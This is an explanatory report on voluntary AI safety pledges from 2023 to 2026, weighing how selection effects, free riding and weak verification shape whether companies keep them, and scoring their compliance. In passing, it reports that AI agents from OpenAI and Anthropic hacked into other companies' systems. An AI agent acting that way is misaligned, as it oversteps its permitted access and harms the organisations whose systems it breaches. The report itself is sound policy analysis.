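# Do Voluntary AI Safety Pledges Help or Hurt When Nobody Checks Them?

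## What the pledges say and how their effect can be judged

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a company's public promise to develop or release artificial intelligence in a way that the law does not require. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier models, have signed several of these pledges, usually at a government's request. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and tell the public what the models can do. In most cases, nobody outside the company is responsible for checking whether it keeps its pledge, and there is no set penalty for breaking it.

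Supporters of voluntary AI safety pledges think they get companies to adopt safer practices years before a legislature could force them to. Critics think the pledges calm the public and give lawmakers a reason to wait. Both could be partly right, but the effect is hard to judge because the companies that sign are not a random sample.

### Promise, check and penalty

A pledge can be backed by verification or sanctions. Verification is a check by someone outside the company on whether it kept its promise. A sanction is a penalty for breaking the promise, such as a fine or expulsion from a scheme. The two often occur together, but a pledge can have one without the other.

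Suppose ten paint makers promise to take the lead out of their paint. They could set up verification without a sanction by letting a university laboratory buy tins at random and publish the results, while agreeing on no consequence for a maker whose paint fails. Or they could agree that their trade association will expel any member that uses lead, but let nobody test the paint. Without verification, that sanction could be applied only if a breach came to light some other way, through a leak, an accident or a confession.

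In the first case, the paint maker might still lose customers after a failed test. That depends on whether customers notice and care, so it is much less certain than a fine.

### The main AI pledges

The first of these pledges came out of the Biden White House in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the seven signers listed in CMSWire's *Biden's Magnificent Seven*, promised to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight of commercial AI systems, but the Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller found no detail on who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the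 September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 went much further. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul with sixteen signers, including companies from China, France and the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American ones. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments' central promise was concrete, with each company agreeing to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France.

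A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does if it finds them. Under the Seoul terms, a company first sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. For example, one threshold might be a model's ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The company then tests for that ability before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. If a model comes close to the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as changing how the model behaves or tightening security around its weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. It goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This pause commitment is, on paper,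 by far the most expensive one any of these companies has made.

But the company makes nearly every judgement in that chain. It sets the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The signers also reserved the right to change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so a company can rewrite much of its framework without clearly breaking the pledge.

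The Seoul text sets weak requirements for outside checks. Companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They should share the more sensitive details with trusted actors such as governments. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they follow their own framework. A company could meet this commitment by saying that outsiders take no part, and the text sets no penalty for companies that break their commitments.

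President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the next pledge at the White House on 29 September 2026. Reporters have used two names for it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, which reproduced the pages that Trump posted online. The White House has since called it "the Accord", which is now the usual name.

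The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, who also relayed reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had drafted the text. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of its four layers:

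1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
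4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with the problems.

The third layer counts as verification in the narrow sense, because someone outside the company checks whether it has the working controls it promised. The company picks its own auditor, but that doesn't disqualify the check, since companies also pick the accountants who audit their books. However, a listed company's financial auditor works to standards that the company did not write and signs an opinion that shareholders can read. Under the accord, the companies still have to work out common standards among themselves, and the auditor's report goes to the board committee. None of the four layers includes publication of the findings or a government review, so an auditor could find that a company's controls had failed without anyone else outside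 the company learning of it. The accord is best thought of as a borderline case, because it provides for verification that informs the board but not the public.

In early December the signers agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, the companies are to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

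The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated penalties for a company that ignores the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also suggested a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. With access to the audit reports, such a board could bring the accord closer to ordinary verification.

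The Dumfries House Principles followed in December 2026, two months after King Charles III invited technology leaders to meet at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that hosts conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the ten principles with help from government and academic figures, according to *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) in The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper. Under the principles, developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse wrote in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear how binding the principles are. Press accounts mention no auditor, deadline or penalty.

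| Pledge | Companies that signed | Role for outsiders | Signers according to |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; eight more in September 2023 | Some third-party oversight, auditor unspecified | CMSWire |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The seven signers of July 2023, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai; others later | Each company explains what role they have, if any | AGORA |
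| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | External auditor reports to the board | Mascellino |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | None reported | LaCasse |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all four pledges, and Microsoft signed all but the accord. This overlap makes the pledges' effect harder to measure, because it leaves few leading companies to compare the signers with.

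### Why "signers behave better" proves little

In a hypothetical industry, some factories sign a promise to pollute less. Before signing, they were already cutting their emissions by 5% a year, perhaps because they had newer equipment, while the other factories managed 2%. Both groups continue at the same rates after the signing. An observer who looks only at the later years sees the signers ahead by 3 percentage points a year and credits the pledge with the whole difference, although the pledge caused none of it.

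The observer has mistaken a selection effect, a difference between signers and non-signers that existed before the pledge, for a result of the pledge. The right comparison is with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the pledge. These signers would have cut 5% a year without it.

Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so researchers estimate it. One common method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the signers' rate after the pledge and subtracts the change in everyone else's. Here that gives (5 − 5) − (2 − 2) = 0, the correct answer. The method also works when a shock hits everyone. If higher fuel prices push the signers to 6% and the others to 3%, looking only at the signers suggests that the pledge gained 1 point, but difference-in-differences still gives (6 − 5) − (3 − 2) = 0.

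The method assumes that signers and non-signers would have followed parallel trends without the pledge, which is doubtful when signing is voluntary. For example, a factory that has just ordered new filters has good reason to sign the same month. Its emissions then fall right after it signs, but because of the filters rather than the pledge.

Non-signers can also react to a pledge. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and signers' annual cuts rise from 5% to 6% while non-signers' cuts fall from 2% to 1% because customers who want the cheapest product switch to them. This is a form of free riding, in which some companies benefit from others' restraint without showing any themselves. Difference-in-differences would estimate the pledge's effect as (6 − 5) − (1 − 2) = 2 percentage points, even though the industry's average cut is still 3.5% a year.

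All of these problems are worse in AI. There are only a handful of frontier companies, and they were already doing some of what they promise. In the Seoul text, the signers affirm their commitment to "current best practices", and Anthropic had published its own safety framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. That framework can't be an effect of the Seoul commitments, but a simple count of signers with frameworks would include it.

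Timing also makes a pledge's effect hard to judge. The September 2026 accord came after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The News International also noted that internal controls and outside auditors, two of the accord's main demands, already appeared in draft state and federal rules. If all six signers hire auditors by the end of December, the reason may be the accord, alarm over the incidents, or a wish to be ready for a law.

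A pledge is easiest to judge when it commits a company to something new that outsiders can see, by a set date. A promise to publish a first safety framework by a given summit is therefore easier to judge than a promise to act with prudence, one of the Dumfries House themes. Pledges in older industries also provide useful evidence, because many firms joined and others did not, which allows comparisons that are not yet possible in AI.

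### Three effects to test

Supporters hope that pledges raise standards, so that companies take more care than they would have otherwise. The way to test this is to make the comparison above, measuring what companies do. Counts of policies published or committees formed are a weaker substitute.

False assurance occurs when a company's pledge leads people to be more confident in its safety than the evidence supports. The term doesn't cover added trust that is justified because the pledge made the company safer, or excess trust that has another cause. Trump said of the accord that "it really is a form of protection", which is the kind of statement that could produce false assurance. Public confidence had room to rise, since 73% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, taken in the two weeks before the signing, worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent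 serious harm to society.

Crowding out means that a pledge makes binding regulation less likely or weaker. The reverse, crowding in, is also possible, and the pledges allow for it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the September accord includes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks, in Basu's account, treated the job as done. To judge the accord's effect on regulation, we have to guess what a legislature would have done without it, which is even harder than guessing what a company would have done. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described Congress as at an impasse and the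 president as opposed to federal legislation. If so, there may have been little federal legislation for the accord to crowd out, at least that autumn.

The three effects can occur together, and a pledge that raises standards can still do harm on balance. Suppose a pledge would provide 1 unit of safety benefit a year, and a law would provide 4 with or without the pledge. Without the pledge, the law takes effect in the second year, and the total over three years is 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 units. With the pledge, lawmakers feel less urgency and the law takes effect a year later, so the total is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The public is 2 units worse off even though every signer kept its promise. If no law had been coming, the same pledge would have added 3 units over the three years.

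## Why a company signs a pledge and when it keeps it

A company decides once whether to sign a pledge, then decides repeatedly over months or years whether to do what it promised. Most of the benefit of signing comes early, while most of the sacrifices needed to keep the promise come later, for instance when a safety test would delay a launch. So a company can have a good reason to sign even if it later has no good reason to keep its word. Economists worked out much of this theory for factories that promise to pollute less, and it applies to AI with some changes.

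### Reasons to sign

*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) divides the motives for voluntary effort into market and political ones. The market motives exist because some customers, workers and investors prefer a company that seems responsible. Recruiting may be a stronger motive in AI than in most industries, because the companies compete hard for a small pool of researchers, some of whom worry about the technology. The political motive is to prevent or shape a law. A company with only this motive will make a voluntary effort if that costs less than the policy it would otherwise face.

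Some motives for signing are defensive. Boycotts, protests and lawsuits cost money and take up managers' time (Lenox 2003, *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*), and a company that follows its industry's standard practices can use that in court as evidence that it wasn't negligent. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) says that investors and customers may also punish a company for staying out of a scheme without rewarding it for joining, which gives the company a reason to sign but little reason to do more. This pressure isn't always enough, since Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the September 2026 accord.

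Regulators sometimes reward signing as well. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its 33/50 programme, which invited companies to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. The agency promised members no special treatment, but Potoski and Prakash cite research in which inspection rates fell 6.6% for members and rose 8% for non-members.

### The sign-or-keep example

A hypothetical company faces a 40% chance of a law that would cost it 100 units. Signing a pledge lowers that chance to 25%, which reduces the expected cost from 40 to 25, so signing is worth 15. Keeping the promise costs 10. If the company breaks the promise and outsiders find out, it loses 30 in customers, staff and goodwill.

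| Choice | Payoff if exposure has a 10% chance | Payoff if exposure has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Don't sign | 0 | 0 |
| Sign and keep | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Sign and break | 15 − 3 = 12 | 15 − 15 = 0 |

The company signs whether the chance of exposure is 10% or 50%, but it breaks its promise at 10% and keeps it at 50%. The switch comes at one in three, where the expected loss from exposure (30 × 1/3) equals the 10 units the company gives up by keeping the promise.

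The 15 units don't affect the second decision, because the company has them whether or not it keeps its word. A stronger threat of legislation therefore makes signing more attractive but doesn't, by itself, make the promise more reliable. It does make the promise more reliable if exposure would raise the chance of a law again. If exposure puts that chance back up to 40%, the company loses another 15 units, for a total of 45, and it keeps its word once the chance of exposure reaches about 22%.

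A more demanding pledge can attract less honest signers. If keeping the promise costs 20 units, a company that signs and complies loses 5 units overall, so no company would sign intending to comply. But if the chance of exposure is 10%, it would still sign, because breaking the promise would gain it 12 units on average. So an impressive promise that outsiders can't check is weak evidence of what the company plans to do.

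### Heading off a campaign for a law

The 15 units depend on somebody wanting a law and being able to get it passed. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models the contest over such a law. In the model, firms first choose how far to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which costs them time and money. If they do, they and the firms compete for influence over lawmakers, and the result determines how much more the firms have to cut. The firms then produce and sell their goods.

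Firms can prevent the campaign by cutting pollution just enough that organising isn't worthwhile. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a campaign would cost the public 20 and win them a law worth 50, a net gain of 30. Voluntary cuts worth slightly more than 30 would therefore prevent it. If organising cost 60, nobody would campaign and the firms would cut nothing. If it cost 2, the firms would have to offer cuts worth more than 48, and they might prefer to fight the law. Firms therefore regulate themselves when the cost of organising is in a middle range, low enough to make the threat credible but high enough that they would rather cut pollution than fight the law.

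Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American releases of 17 toxic chemicals that no law then limited. Total releases fell 40% between 1987 and 1992. They used conservation group membership per head in each state to measure the threat of a law. Releases were lower in states with more members, even after allowing for the possibility that pollution itself drives people to join. This fits the model, but factories in those states probably face other kinds of pressure from conservationists too. The cuts also came just after the federal government began requiring companies to disclose their releases, so outsiders could see whether they were falling.

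Society can gain in this model even when the voluntary cuts are smaller than the law would have required. In the example, the public gets cuts worth 30 instead of 50, but it saves the 20 that the campaign would have cost, and the firms save their lobbying budgets. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, voluntary action leaves both consumers and firms better off. One condition is that it doesn't make a later public campaign less effective. If a pledge makes lawmakers complacent, so that the same campaign would win cuts worth only 40, the firms can prevent the campaign by offering cuts worth 20. The public is then 10 units worse off than if the firms had done nothing.

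The model also assumes that voluntary cuts are binding. A firm might make them so by building them into its machinery, or by selling an environmental group the legal right to dictate its methods. An unverified AI pledge is a promise about future conduct that the company can drop, so the public may call off its campaign and get nothing in return.

### Bargaining with a regulator

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a negotiation in which a regulator and a firm try to agree on a cut in pollution. If they fail, a law follows with some probability. Segerson and Miceli show that with a single firm, there is always a deal that benefits both sides.

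Suppose the ideal cut is 10 units, the law would require all of it, and a cut costs the firm the square of its size, so 10 units cost 100. If the law has a 25% chance of passing, the firm expects to pay 25 without a deal, so it would accept any certain cut of up to 5 units, which would cost at most 25. The law's expected cut is only 2.5 units. If the regulator cares only about the size of the cut, any deal between 2.5 and 5 units suits both sides, and where they settle depends on their bargaining skill.

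With a 64% chance of a law, the firm would accept up to 8 units. It might accept more, because a voluntary agreement can let it choose cheaper methods. If those methods save 36%, the full 10 units cost it 64, the same as it expects to pay if talks fail. This fits Segerson and Miceli's result that a high enough chance of legislation makes the ideal cut possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a firm that bargains well could still negotiate a smaller one. Society gains because the regulator can reject any deal that is worse than waiting to see whether the law passes.

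That conclusion holds only if the regulator has a real alternative. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may instead use voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition has ruled out stronger ones. The September 2026 accord looks more like this case, at least at the federal level, where a law seemed unlikely.

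It also needs a firm that keeps to the deal. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, removes that assumption. If the firm breaks its promise, the regulator's only response is to seek the law, which arrives later. The firm keeps its promise only if

C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)].

Here C(B) is the cost of the promised cut, C(L) is the cost of the cut the law would require, and x(L) is what the firm would spend on lobbying over the law. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives today to a future cost. If the law and the lobbying would together cost 100 and δ is 0.6, the firm keeps a promise that costs 50 and breaks one that costs 70. It signs in both cases, because even a broken promise postpones the 100, which then counts as only 60 today.

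In this model, the agreement never reaches the ideal level of protection. It can still be better than a law that lobbyists have weakened, but the threat of a weak law also gives companies less reason to keep the agreement. The discount factor may be a particular problem in AI, because a company that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry won't give much weight to a law that might arrive in the third year.

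Economists also disagree about the effect of a very strong threat of regulation. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when the threat is strong. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, however, a strong enough threat can end self-regulation. Part of the explanation is that in a negotiated agreement, as Fleckinger and Glachant note, the regulator commits to hold off further policy, while a firm that acts alone gets no such commitment.

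In this respect, the AI pledges are closer to companies acting alone, even though governments helped arrange them. Both the 2023 White House commitments and the 2026 accord allow for later regulation, and neither protects signers from it.

Moving early can even be a bargaining tactic. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm that cuts some pollution before talks begin leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law, so the regulator puts less effort into getting one. This weaker threat of a law leads to an agreement that leaves society worse off than if the firm had waited. When a law is possible but an agreement is not, the early cuts make society better off.

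### Free riders and companies looking for cover

When several companies face the same possible law, each would rather let the others sign and keep a pledge. If its rivals' pledge makes the law less likely, a company that signs nothing still gains the 15 units from the example, while one that signs and keeps its pledge gains only 5. Segerson and Miceli find that the temptation to rely on others can make an agreement less likely.

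But sometimes the pledge will fail unless a particular company joins. That company is choosing between 5 units and nothing, so it signs. Lenox describes research in which firms stay in a scheme because they fear it will collapse, provided that membership is less of a burden than the regulation or public anger they would otherwise face. Large companies are the most likely to be in this position. They also suffer most when a competitor damages the whole industry's reputation. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, shares in other chemical companies fell too.

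A shared reputation also attracts companies that want to hide their carelessness. If outsiders can't tell careful members from careless ones, a careless company gains more by joining than one already known to be careful. Economists call this adverse selection, because the scheme attracts the members its founders least want. Lenox calls members that join without making the effort "laggards" and argues that Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, attracted many of them. Some careful companies may then stay out and do the work on their own.

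Lenox proposes checking members and expelling those that don't comply. In a comparison of four trade-association programmes, the ones that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members, but with only four programmes, the difference could easily have another cause. Expulsion also does nothing about companies that never joined, and antitrust law stops members from punishing them.

The same scheme can improve some members' conduct and worsen others'. *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) models membership as having two effects on a plant. It relieves some pressure, because inspectors and campaigners turn to non-members, but it also invites closer public scrutiny. The more the plant emits, the greater the risk that its owner will be accused of greenwashing, or presenting a green image that doesn't match its conduct.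 In the model, the relief is the stronger effect for plants below a certain level of emissions, so they pollute more as members than they would have outside, while members above that level pollute less. More public scrutiny lowers the level and leaves fewer free riders.

Zhang and Khanna tested this on the 33/50 program. Among plants that joined in the first year, they estimated that members below the line emitted 113% more than they would have as non-members, while members above it emitted 55% less. When they added later joiners, they no longer detected any free riding, but members above the line still cut emissions by far more than members below it. The evidence that scrutiny leads big polluters to cut emissions is therefore stronger than the evidence that membership leads small polluters to emit more.

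### Pledges as clubs

A voluntary programme can overcome free riding if it offers members a benefit it can deny to outsiders. Potoski and Prakash compare such programmes to clubs. A golf club can turn away people who haven't paid, and many members can enjoy the course at once. In a voluntary programme, the benefit is a badge that signals to customers, investors and officials that a company behaves better than the law requires. In return, the company's main obligation is to meet the programme's standards.

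Suppose the badge in the sign-or-keep example brings in business worth 12. An honest member now gets 5 + 12 = 17, more than the 15 an outsider gets. But a member that breaks its promise gets 24 if the chance of exposure is 10%. The badge gives companies a reason to join, but no new reason to comply. Potoski and Prakash say that to get members to comply, a club needs "swords", meaning outside audits, published information and sanctions.

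A club also has to choose how strict to be. Demanding standards make the badge more valuable but put companies off, while easy ones attract members whose behaviour hardly changes. Having more members makes the badge better known, but if every company has it, it can't distinguish the good ones. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) formally models the tension between this crowding and the temptation to free ride.

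A club could also earn a good name and then quietly lower its standards. The International Organization for Standardization, which runs a widely used environmental standard, makes this difficult. A change needs approval from two-thirds of the members that helped to develop the standard and three-quarters of all members that vote. By contrast, each signer of the Seoul commitments can rewrite its own safety framework.

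### How a promise can bind without inspectors

The theories so far treat a company as a single decision-maker that breaks any promise when doing so is profitable. Some sociologists think this misses how companies work. In what Potoski and Prakash call the communitarian view, managers in an industry share norms, learn from each other and come to see certain conduct as part of doing the job properly. The United Nations Global Compact, a corporate responsibility programme, relies on this kind of learning. Companies may also break promises because they don't know how to keep them, in which case training would help more than punishment.

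Repeat customers can also enforce a promise. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist that has reason to supply low environmental quality if it sells to consumers only once. If it sells to them repeatedly, it can do better by building a reputation for quality.

Much of this fits the sign-or-keep example. Employees see what inspectors would see, and if staff who might resign or talk to a reporter raise the chance of exposure from 10% to 35%, the company keeps its promise without an auditor. Repeat customers raise the loss from exposure above 30 units. Internal routines make compliance cheaper. Once a company has hired a testing team and written its procedures, testing the next model might cost 4 units instead of 10, and the company would then do better by keeping its promise once the chance of exposure exceeds about 13%. The example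 leaves out managers who keep a promise simply because it is a promise.

Some industries have governed themselves. Lenox lists safety in nuclear power, shipping rules and a commodity futures exchange. Some older cases involved harsh enforcement. Lobstermen in parts of New England, for example, cut the buoys off the traps of people who overfished. Companies today can't legally do anything like that to a rival, and Lenox doubts that shame and peer pressure are enough, based on the chemical industry in the early 1990s. That evidence covers only one industry in one period, but it shows that norms and professional networks don't guarantee compliance.

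### A few companies in close competition

Frontier AI has so few leading companies that people notice when any one of them doesn't sign a pledge, and a single refusal could plausibly make the pledge fail. All of the theories therefore predict that most of these companies will sign, including those that don't intend to change anything, so we can't work out which theory is right from who signs.

Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, derives a "toughest firm principle", under which the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome of negotiations. If that firm is the one most opposed to controls, we would expect a joint AI pledge to require less than the more careful signers already do on their own. The Seoul text, with its "as appropriate" and "if at all", seems worded to suit every signer, although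 governments also use such language in negotiations.

The theories differ more on when companies will keep their promises. If the threat of a law drives their effort, companies should do more when a serious bill is advancing and less after it fails. If norms and routines drive it, testing teams should keep working when political pressure drops. Club theory predicts little extra effort from a pledge that nearly every leading company has signed and none can be expelled from, because signing no longer sets a company apart. Companies that want credit for being careful would have to earn it through their own policies.

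Close competition also makes each company's choice depend on what its rivals do. Say that keeping a promise costs a company 10 when its rivals keep theirs, but 25 when they don't, because it launches later than they do and loses customers. If being exposed for breaking the promise costs 30, a 50% chance of exposure makes the average cost of breaking it 15. Each company then keeps its promise only if it expects its rivals to keep theirs, so the same pledge could hold for years and then collapse after one visible breach. At a 10% chance of exposure, the average cost of breaking the promise is only 3, and each company breaks it whatever its rivals do.

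Rivals might make a broken pledge more likely to be exposed, since they understand each other's products and would gain if a competitor were embarrassed. But they might also keep quiet, for fear that a scandal would lead to a law that restricts all of them.

AI safety differs from pollution most in what outsiders can measure. American factories had to report their toxic releases, so outsiders could catch a greenwasher by checking its own numbers. There is no comparable public measure of how dangerous an AI model is or how carefully a company tested it. A company's chance of being caught therefore depends on which promise it breaks. Anyone can check whether it published a safety framework by the promised date, but very few people would know if it cut its tests short to meet a launch date. By the arithmetic above, companies should keep the first kind of promise much more often than the second.

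## How far AI companies have done what they pledged

Two of the pledges, the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, are old enough to have a record. Neither provided for inspections, so academics and non-profit groups have checked compliance, mostly by reading what the companies publish about themselves. They found that signers kept many of their promises to publish something, though often late or only in part. Public information usually isn't enough to tell whether companies kept promises about their internal practices, such as guarding a model's weights.

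### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signers, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got a 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 if they didn't or if the researchers found no relevant document.

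One indicator comes from a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. The White House never said what empowering a team means, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own test. To pass, a company had to name such a team and have documents showing that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, on evidence that they built trust and safety assessments into their launch process and let their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other fourteen companies, including OpenAI, scored 0. Each indicator is worth one thirtieth of the total, so OpenAI lost 3.3 percentage points on this one.

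OpenAI still came first, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic got 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%.

The order at the top means little, because a single indicator separates OpenAI from Anthropic and the scoring involved a lot of judgement. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, which the whole team then settled. If both had scored at random, they would have disagreed on about 240. But the gap between OpenAI and Apple is much too wide to come from scoring errors.

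| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can and can't do, and how they did in safety tests | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Advance safety research and privacy, and protect children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangers | 53% |
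| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders probe models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
| Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who find weaknesses | 34% |
| Weight security | Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 17% |

The result for weight security looks alarming. Wang and colleagues looked for three protections: a secure environment for the weights, access only for staff who need it, and a programme to detect insiders who might steal them. They list eleven companies with a score of zero, and no company had all three. (They also give an average of 23%, apparently because their detailed score table credits Palantir with all three protections, although their text puts it among the eleven.)

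A company that scored 0 may still have guarded its weights. The companies promised to protect the weights but not to describe how, and a description could help a thief. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would get a 0, while one could get a 1 by publishing a good description of controls that its staff ignore.

The watermarking score, by contrast, overstates what companies have done. Many got full marks because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average drops from 53% to about 47%. Wang and colleagues also scored companies generously when their conduct was mixed. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

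Public reporting is a fairer test than the other commitments because the companies promised to publish, so one that published nothing didn't keep its promise. All sixteen companies described what their models can do. According to the detailed scores, only five published safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Outsiders can check both kinds of publication equally easily, so the risk of getting caught doesn't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that describing a model's abilities helps to sell it. However, the commitments covered only new models more powerful than existing ones, so a company like Salesforce, which isn't mainly a model developer, may have had little to report.

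The scores of 64% for public reporting and 17% for weight security can't be used to test the theory that companies mostly keep the promises outsiders can check, though they seem to fit it. The scoring method would give weight security a low score even if every company guarded its weights perfectly and kept quiet about it.

### Who published a safety framework

The central promise at Seoul, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. The deadline was 10 February 2025. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the results in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 it looked like this:

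| Status | Original sixteen signers | Later signers |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

So ten of the original sixteen had published a framework. METR (2025) had already listed the same twelve companies in March, just after the deadline, although xAI's framework was still a draft. No other signer published one in the next nine months. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, but METR doesn't count either as a framework for severe risks.

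Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework by June 2026, more than two years after they signed the pledge. Publishing one was the pledge's most concrete promise, and neither company was penalized for ignoring it.

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, applied a stricter test than METR did, grading the content of each company's policy as well as its existence. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that ten of the sixteen original signers had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. The ten included Meta and xAI, which METR counts as having published a framework. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Six original signers also lack a severe-risk framework on METR's list, so the failing grades may mostly reflect missing documents.

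The two counts are compatible. About six in ten of the original signers published something that qualifies as a framework, and about four in ten published one that the Midas Project considered complete. The second figure depends on how the watchdog interpreted a loosely worded text. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague even at companies outside its list of ten.

The evidence on whether companies follow the frameworks they have published comes from the companies themselves. In 2026, Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, that they had put most of their frameworks into practice. The institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and xAI as still putting theirs into practice.

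### Missed deadlines and disputed breaches

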